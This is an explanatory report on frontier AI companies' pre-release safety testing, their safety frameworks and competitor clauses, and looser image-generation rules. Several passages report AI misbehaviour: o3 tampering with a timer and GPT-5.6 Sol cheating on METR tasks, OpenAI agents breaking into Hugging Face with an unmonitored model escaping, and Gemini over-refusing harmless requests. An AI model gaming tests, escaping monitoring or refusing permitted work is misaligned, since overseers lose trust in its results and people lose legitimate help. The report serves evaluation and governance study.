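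Companies often begin testing before training ends, on saved versions of the model called checkpoints. This saves time, but a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test a version other than the one the company releases. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Google told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card.

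### The timeline

| Model | Launch | Known testing time | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | At launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | 12 weeks late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Unknown | 3 weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Unknown | None |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers, 15 days for METR | At launch |
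| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unknown | 6 weeks late |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | At launch |

The figures for GPT-4 and o3 come from a Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff.

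These figures are not directly comparable, because the six months cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the figure of less than a week covers only some of o3's testers. METR's own access is a fairer comparison, and it grew from about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 15 days with o3, by OpenAI's count. METR got GPT-5 four weeks before release, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the extra access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

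GPT-4's six months of testing is also an unusual starting point, since OpenAI had not waited for studies of GPT-3's biases and had hurried ChatGPT out in two weeks. The test was exceptionally long for OpenAI, GPT-4 was a very large advance, and the company had never made six months of testing a rule.

### Late and missing reports

Companies that published safety reports late, or not at all, often justified this by how they labelled the model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when it opened the model to users on 25 March 2025, and published a short model card on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Google had similarly defended Bard's lighter review in 2023 by calling Bard a preview.

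The labels had some basis in what the companies had promised. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and five other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released. The White House later changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had a stronger model than GPT-4.1, so it could skip the report without breaking the promise as worded. But a model that isn't its company's best can still be widely used, and GPT-4.1 was a major product for software developers.

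Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had published evidence of keeping their promises by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% against an average of 52%. But the scores did not account for how late the evidence appeared, and OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after launch.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has the weakest record of the leading American companies. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. It published the card for Grok 4.1 at launch that November, but named no outside testers in it and reported no tests of whether the model could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. It still relied on the Grok 4.1 card, although it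 took benchmark scores from the newer Grok 4.3. An outside panel of seven experts, not the institute itself, awarded the grades, and they gave xAI an F.

OpenAI, by contrast, published system cards at launch for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so any lower standard set by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not last at the company. California now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they launch a new frontier model, so any improvement since that requirement began would be hard to attribute to rivals' good example.

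Some cards have also become much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, ran to 244 pages, although the model was not on general sale. Grok 4.1's test results fit on about three pages. But length is a poor guide to quality. In a review of a separate Anthropic report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. OpenAI revised or extended the card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in the month the model came out, once to correct scores from a health test it had set up wrongly, and it listed the changes.

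### Whether automated tests make up for the lost time

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also argued that because it increasingly updates models without retraining them from scratch, it needs tests that can keep up, supplemented by deeper reviews.

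Automated tests can check more cases than people can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. OpenAI also used other AI models to attack Astra's safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task.

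People still have to check what automated checks flag. When METR tested o3, the model tampered with the timer in 5 of 24 attempts at a task that rewarded fast code. METR looked for such cases by inspecting unusually high scores and, on other tasks, by having another model flag suspicious runs. It explained in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that both methods raised many false alarms. For three groups of tasks, METR's staff then read every run and found far more attempts at cheating than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed.

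In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated attempts in which Sol cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and more computing time would not have solved the problem.

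Other tests are slow because they need people. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does at a dangerous task, such as planning work with a virus. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. It also found no mention of a controlled trial by OpenAI since GPT-5. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, TechBriefly reported. On o3's schedule, that would have been after the launch.

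The argument about smaller updates is stronger, and METR has partly accepted it. In November 2025 it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding update, a lighter review than it had given GPT-5. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the update low-risk. It also projected a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. Sol's time horizon of 11 hours in June fits that projection, but only if cheating counts as failure.

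The lighter review depended partly on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide its reasoning, and METR did not verify this. METR also left out the risk that the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, because a convincing assessment might have needed much closer cooperation with the company. Small updates also add up, as the stages of GPT-2's release did. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's hacking abilities roughly similar to those of Opus 4.6, but that comparison covers only one update.

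### What outside testers could not examine

METR had only "a relatively short time" to test o3, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and used only simple software to let the model work in steps and use tools. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It also could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. This is a serious gap because companies use these tests to show that a model is below a threshold.

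The survey for the *AI Safety Index* gives a more recent picture:

| Model | Outside testers before release | Longest access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the US and UK government institutes | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not disclosed |
| Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Not disclosed |
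| Grok 4.1 | None named | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's testers therefore had about as long with GPT-5.5 as METR had with o3, and less than METR had with GPT-5. The kind of access also matters. OpenAI and Meta provided versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, while Google only switched off its filters. Google published its own summary of the testers' findings. OpenAI let some testers publish their findings, but it had to approve anything based on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review of its report on Sol did not change the report's conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked parts of it.

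Extra weeks of testing before launch would not answer every question about a model's safety. METR has said since o3 that testing a finished model's abilities is not enough to manage its risks. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

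### Whether competition shortened the tests

The Financial Times' sources named competition as the reason for o3's short testing schedule. The Decoder's summary mentions Meta, Google and xAI, while TechBriefly's mentions DeepSeek. That looks more like a general race than a response to one rival's launch. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which also suggests that competition influenced its timing. OpenAI would probably have adopted faster tests anyway as it began updating its models more often. But efficiency does not explain why staff complained of too little time, and the updates were so frequent partly because of competition.

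It is harder to show that rivals matched the change. Google, Anthropic and xAI have never published a figure like GPT-4's six months, so outsiders can't tell whether their testing has become shorter. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing how persuasive its models were before releasing them, but its main competitors did not follow. Google studied whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate human participants, and Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on campaigns to discourage people from voting. On this evidence, shorter testing is a ratchet only if OpenAI's rivals also shortened their testing without disclosing it.

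After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed when it tested its models. Outside testers had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were widely using it. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it, and then restricted access at first. Meta had already had outsiders finish testing Muse Spark before its staff widely used it, but there is no sign that OpenAI was copying Meta.

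There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI tested for longer. It released Astra on 3 September, less than ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and planned to expand access from a few organisations to all paying users within days. That same week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI paused training later that month, too late to give anyone more time to test Astra before its launch.

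## Safety frameworks and the clauses that tie them to rivals, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published rules for when it would strengthen its safeguards, and promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the clearest example so far of a norm tightening across the industry. But at least six of those organisations allowed themselves to consider competitors' models when deciding how careful to be, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

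### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted of if-then promises. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company could not put those safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment, as GovAI explains. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

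OpenAI published its first framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind published its first eight months after Anthropic; the list of versions on its *Frontier Safety* page begins on 17 May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Williams and colleagues add Shanghai AI Lab.

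Some of these companies read one another's documents. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped it choose which dangers to track. This is good evidence of imitation, because OpenAI had little to gain from crediting its competitors.

### Amodei's account of the Race to the Top

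Anthropic had hoped that others would follow, and its chief executive explains why they did in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since companies improve out of self-interest without anyone coordinating them.

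He admits that although a company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it leads the field, its lead also makes the whole field move faster. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though nobody has measured either effect.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is an anecdote from an executive who has an interest in it being true. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether the company would follow it when a launch is at stake. xAI, for example, has a framework despite its weak record on testing and safety reports.

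Other explanations fit parts of the spread at least as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies, so other companies could have taken the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic. Governments were also applying pressure. OpenAI, Google and others made safety commitments to the White House two months before Anthropic's policy appeared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline is a much better explanation than the influence of job candidates for why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the same month. Google DeepMind published its first framework a few days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI fits Amodei's theory best, since it published within three months of Anthropic and well before the deadline.

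When Anthropic (2026) revised the policy, it credited the original with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, and this mostly did not happen. The test results were too ambiguous to persuade them. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

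The new laws make it hard for large developers to abandon their frameworks entirely. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it complies with the laws, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own rules. Companies can still change what their frameworks require, and several have.

### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful. The wording has changed several times:

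| Date | Company | What the framework allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lower safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
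| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjust safeguards if another developer has a dangerous system "without instituting comparable safeguards" |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes the February line, but may adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |

Anthropic's 2023 exception was for fighting a dangerous rival, and it applied only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe and only in consultation with governments. In 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause that covered matching a careless rival. It argued that in such a case the extra risk from its own model would be "small", and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The changelog for that version describes eleven notable changes, but this clause is not among them.

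OpenAI set four conditions for using its clause:

1. It must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards.
2. The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show this.

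OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary published the same day, mentions only systems that a rival releases. The clause itself covers both those and systems that a rival has developed but not released, although OpenAI could confirm little about a model it cannot use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not clearly apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release could lower OpenAI's standard without a formal adjustment.

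Google DeepMind's deletion in September 2025 was less of a reversal than it appears, because the new version still argued that some precautions lose much of their social value if other companies do not take them. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary from July 2026, describes a similar argument about security, mainly the protection of model weights from theft. But Google DeepMind evidently did not wait for other companies before strengthening its own security. In April 2026, version 3.1 added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

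Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define a model's danger partly by what else is available. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be critical. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools.

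OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's new release therefore cannot move the threshold and can affect only the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model has crossed it.

### Whether any company has used its clause

No company appears to have announced using one of these clauses. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that a race in which the least careful developers set the pace "has not yet arisen", and kept that sentence in the July version. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models did not involve the clause, because gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

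OpenAI could plausibly have argued that GLM-5.3, with its strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, met the first condition for using such a clause. Instead, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because Astra was probably the more dangerous model, and a weaker rival would have been a poor excuse.

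OpenAI's own models strained its safety framework more than its rivals' models did. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite only in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had come close to that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing power, a heavy burden during a race with rivals. In late September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the framework for its new practices as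 still in progress.

### What a company would have to establish

Companies justify the clauses on grounds of marginal risk. Williams and colleagues, who examined this argument for GovAI in October 2025, divide it into three steps. The company must show that:

1. **The rival's model has crossed a capability threshold.** Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. What a rival publishes about its model may be incomplete or exaggerated.
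2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** A company may keep some of its safeguards secret, and outsiders may not be able to detect others by using the model. Two companies can also get equally good results from different techniques.
3. **Lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.** This depends on the kind of harm.

Mistakes in the first two steps are likely to favor the company making them, because a company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates that model's safeguards is allowed to do something cheaper. Anthropic added protection when it was unsure about Opus 4, but under a competitor clause a company may remove protection because it misjudged a rival's model.

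For deliberate misuse, the third step depends on three further conditions. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon. One company's model will give it, and a second company, with an equally capable model, is considering lowering its own safeguards. Doing so leaves the total risk unchanged only if the terrorist knows that the first model will help, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions, because the terrorist may have heard only of the better-known model, or may lack the equipment and skill to run an open-weight one. They consider the third condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and people can combine them.

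The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a poorly safeguarded chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 50 million users would harm 50 people. If a rival with 400 million users then lowered its safeguards to match, it would harm another 400.

The risk of losing control also adds up across models. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes roughly doubles with two such models and rises to about 9.6% with ten. Escaped models might also exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse.

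### How the clauses could lower standards

Williams and colleagues describe a sudden and a gradual way for standards to fall. In the sudden one, a single company loosens its safeguards and many others use their clauses at the same time. Suppose that each of the five firms from the earlier illustration stays strict only while the other four do, and that E loosens. A, B, C and D then loosen together. If E becomes strict again, each of the other four still has three loose rivals, so none of them returns to being strict. The firms would have created a ratchet by adopting the same clause and using it whenever they could.

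OpenAI's fourth condition, that its safeguards stay stricter than the careless developer's, would limit how far safeguards fall. OpenAI could not start another round of cuts by going below that developer's level, but it could still lower its safeguards nearly that far.

In the gradual version, small increases in risk compound unnoticed. Anthropic's clause referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's rules out a "meaningful" one, but neither company gave a number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

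The law may discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it can hardly claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to the operator of an asbestos mine. Suppose a worker was exposed at five mines, each run by a different operator, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. The European Union's code of practice seems to let a company compare its models with open ones when deciding how well to secure its weights, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

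### The case for the clauses

The companies' reasoning is most convincing for misuse and theft, where an attacker may need only one unprotected model. If equivalent help is easy to find elsewhere, a company that keeps strict safeguards spends time and money, and probably turns away some legitimate users, without making the world much safer. It may also lose customers to a careless rival, and with them the income that pays for its safety research.

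Companies would probably make such comparisons even if they did not write them down. OpenAI's clause at least requires it to announce an adjustment, which gives critics and governments a chance to object. A clause might also deter a company from loosening its safeguards, because it gains less from doing so if it expects its rivals to follow.

But Williams and colleagues point out that strictness may also attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation. Amodei's theory depends on the same advantages, so Anthropic was relying on strictness to help it while keeping a clause for occasions when it does not. The two positions are compatible if some strict measures put a company at a greater disadvantage than others. Publishing a framework is a small burden and may help a company recruit better staff, but better recruiting is unlikely to make up for a long pause in training.

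### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors did not.

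Competition was one of Anthropic's reasons for easing its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company might be unable to meet. A study by RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

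Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its rivals. The main ones concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that marks a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The July 2026 version sets them out by situation:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
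| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | To delay until it at least matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

People who worry about an AI race usually have the last situation in mind. Under the old policy, Anthropic was strict by default, and a careless rival could justify an exception. Now, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, its promise to delay takes effect only if every competitor at that level is careful. Firm D in the illustration likewise stays strict only if all four of its rivals do. If a careless developer released the weights of a highly capable model, this condition might never be met again.

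The July version also made the second definition of "highly capable" harder to meet. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, so it would not count a model as having crossed it if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

Anthropic said that no rival's release started the revision, since the careless race it feared had not yet happened. It acted in anticipation, much as OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of rumours about Claude. Some of Anthropic's earlier changes also had little to do with competitors. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, eight days before it first used ASL-3, it dropped a requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing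 that large numbers of outside users were the greater danger.

### Defenders and critics of the revision

Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Semafor reported that a board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The new version also added requirements that Anthropic report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers, and publish goals so that others can see if it misses them.

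Anthropic has met at least one of those goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that in October 2026 the company had finished an automated system for finding ways past its filters against biological weapons, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027. The aim was a system at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. The goal was difficult, but Anthropic chose it, and reaching it did not require delaying a model.

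Critics object more to the broken promise than to the new duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic alone would decide whether that was the case.

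The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported in July 2026 that companies' pledges to pause had weakened. The finding fits GovAI's worry that Anthropic's rivals would use the revision as an excuse, but it does not show that any of them did. One rival, Google DeepMind, raised its security standard less than two months after the revision.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea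 Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

If Amodei is right about recruits, customers and journalists, they should be able to punish a company for dropping a practice as well as reward it for adopting one. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases twelve days after the statement, but the timing alone does not show that the statement influenced the decision.

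## Looser rules for generated images and video, 2024 to 2025

At the start of 2024, ChatGPT would not draw politicians or celebrities, and Google had tuned its chatbot Gemini to avoid drawing real people. In August 2024, xAI released an image generator that would draw almost any public figure. OpenAI dropped its ban in March 2025 but did not name xAI as a reason, and it kept its bans on sexual images and on imitating living artists. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults, but it had not launched them by December 2026.

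### What companies refused in early 2024

OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023 with several safeguards against generating images of public figures. ChatGPT rewrote each request and removed public figures' names before sending it to the image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). For example, it changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to one for "a political leader" doing the same. Other filters refused some requests outright or checked the finished image. When OpenAI tested 500 invented requests for public figures, an early version of the model produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. In a test of 500 harder requests, taken from a trial with real users, about 0.7% of the images showed a public figure.

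For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also relaxed its filters for sexual and violent training images, which had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It added narrower filters for the worst material, including some hate symbols.

DALL-E 3 refused to imitate living artists. ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which The Decoder published, were stricter and excluded any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso.

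Other companies worried mostly about deception. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, reviewed the rules of ChatGPT, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All four banned misleading images, and most banned images that could damage election integrity, according to NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). ChatGPT also banned images of political figures. But when the centre tested the tools, all four failed to enforce their rules at least some of the time.

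### Google's pause on pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let Gemini generate images of people. It had tuned the feature to avoid depicting violence, sexual content and real people, and to show people of different ethnicities. Users soon got pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google's tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, and that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended", refusing harmless requests. Google therefore adopted its strictest rule in response to complaints that Gemini was already too careful.

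Much of the pressure was political. Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. House Republicans shared a newspaper's story about the pictures and captioned it "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. The affair may also have influenced OpenAI, which tested its new image generator a year later on requests for the founding fathers. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison thought Gemini's mistakes had inspired the test.

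### Grok-2 and what it allowed

Elon Musk's company xAI added image generation to its chatbot Grok in mid-August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The feature used Flux, a model made by Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that had launched two weeks earlier. Anyone who paid for X, Musk's social network, could generate images with Grok.

NPR got Grok to make pictures of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump holding guns, and fake security-camera footage of people stuffing ballot boxes. ChatGPT refused the ballot-box request, although OpenAI's testers had found in 2023 that asking for security-camera footage could get DALL-E 3 to make misleading pictures it would otherwise refuse.

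Grok's limits were inconsistent. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*, got an image of Barack Obama in a coffin but could not get one of Harris in handcuffs. When she asked for a nude picture of Taylor Swift, Grok produced a clothed one. But The Guardian got pictures of Swift and Harris in lingerie, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024). Grok drew a Nazi for NPR but refused to draw a member of the Ku Klux Klan with a gun. xAI had not published detailed rules, as GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* noted, so users had to learn them by trial and error.

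Some of Grok's limits changed within days. On the Wednesday after the launch, X users posted nude images made with Grok, but NPR could not make any on Thursday. By Friday, Grok would no longer draw people holding guns, though it would still draw them with a "model gun". Either xAI or Black Forest Labs had apparently tightened the rules because of the bad publicity.

None of these abilities was new. Axios counted dozens of free image generators that would make violent or pornographic pictures, and anyone had been able to download Stable Diffusion since 2022. Grok mattered more than these tools because it was part of a major social network and gave ChatGPT's users a well-known alternative to compare. One user quoted by Digital Trends wrote that Grok would draw real people while ChatGPT refused, and that "this instantly makes Grok 10x more fun". Such comparisons might begin to set a new minimum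 for rivals, though a few enthusiastic posts don't show how many people agreed. OpenAI and Adobe, which makes the image generator Firefly, kept their restrictions at the time.

### OpenAI drops its ban on public figures

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator based on its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) set out the new rules. ChatGPT would now draw adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them. It would draw hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context if the picture did not clearly endorse an extremist cause. It would also generally depict violence in art and fiction.

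OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT handled physical traits. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT had added details of race and gender to vague requests to show a wider range of people. OpenAI now emphasised following any description the user gave, even if the result was historically inaccurate. ChatGPT also stopped refusing requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian.

That week, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI was replacing blanket refusals with a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She thought employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. She argued that it was easy to imagine the worst use of a picture and forget the ordinary pleasure of making a joke, or the good uses that a ban would prevent. In her view, refusing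 to change someone's eyes or weight had wrongly implied that these traits were offensive, and a complete ban on swastikas could prevent serious discussion of history.

Jang preferred an opt-out list for public figures because OpenAI would otherwise have to decide who was important enough to protect. But a list only helps people who know about it, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. A list of public figures also does little for a private person whose photograph someone else uploads.

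OpenAI still prohibited erotic images, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), extremist propaganda and instructions for making weapons. Users could not make photorealistic pictures of children who were public figures, or edit photographs of any child. ChatGPT still refused to imitate the styles of living artists, which OpenAI called a conservative choice. It allowed the styles of studios, and users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

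### Why OpenAI changed its rules

Jang credited the looser rules partly to better technical controls. OpenAI published results for the whole system, including ChatGPT's own refusals:

| Test | Forbidden image produced | Acceptable request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from outside testers trying to break the rules | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| The same, for violent, abusive or hateful images only | 4.8% | 20.5% |
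| Requests modelled on real use | 6.8% | 0.7% |

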